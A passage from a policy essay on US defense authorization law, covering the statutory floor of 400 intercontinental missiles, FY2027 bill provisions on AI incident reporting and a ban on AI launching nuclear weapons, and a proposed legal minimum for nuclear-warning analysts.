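The same act does set a minimum for missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that Congress has barred the Air Force every year since fiscal 2017 from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and that section 1632 now writes that number into the permanent law on the armed forces. The Federation calls the figure arbitrary. Even if it is, the number is easy to check, and an official who wants fewer missiles has to persuade Congress.

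The fiscal 2027 act was still unfinished in October 2026. The House committee's version would create a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A Senate bill summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That would be firmer than section 1638, but it too covers launch, not warning. None of these proposals would count or fund warning analysts.

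A statute can stop a secretary from closing an office, but a later Congress can repeal it. The House version, for example, would abolish two semi-independent space offices that Congress itself had established.

A provision for warning analysts could copy the missile minimum by setting a minimum number of qualified people and separate teams, with its own budget line so that nobody could spend the money elsewhere. The number could go in a classified annex. The provision would also need a penalty for falling short. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's defense bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. A secretary who left analyst posts empty could automatically face the same restriction, without Congress having to notice the shortfall and write a letter.
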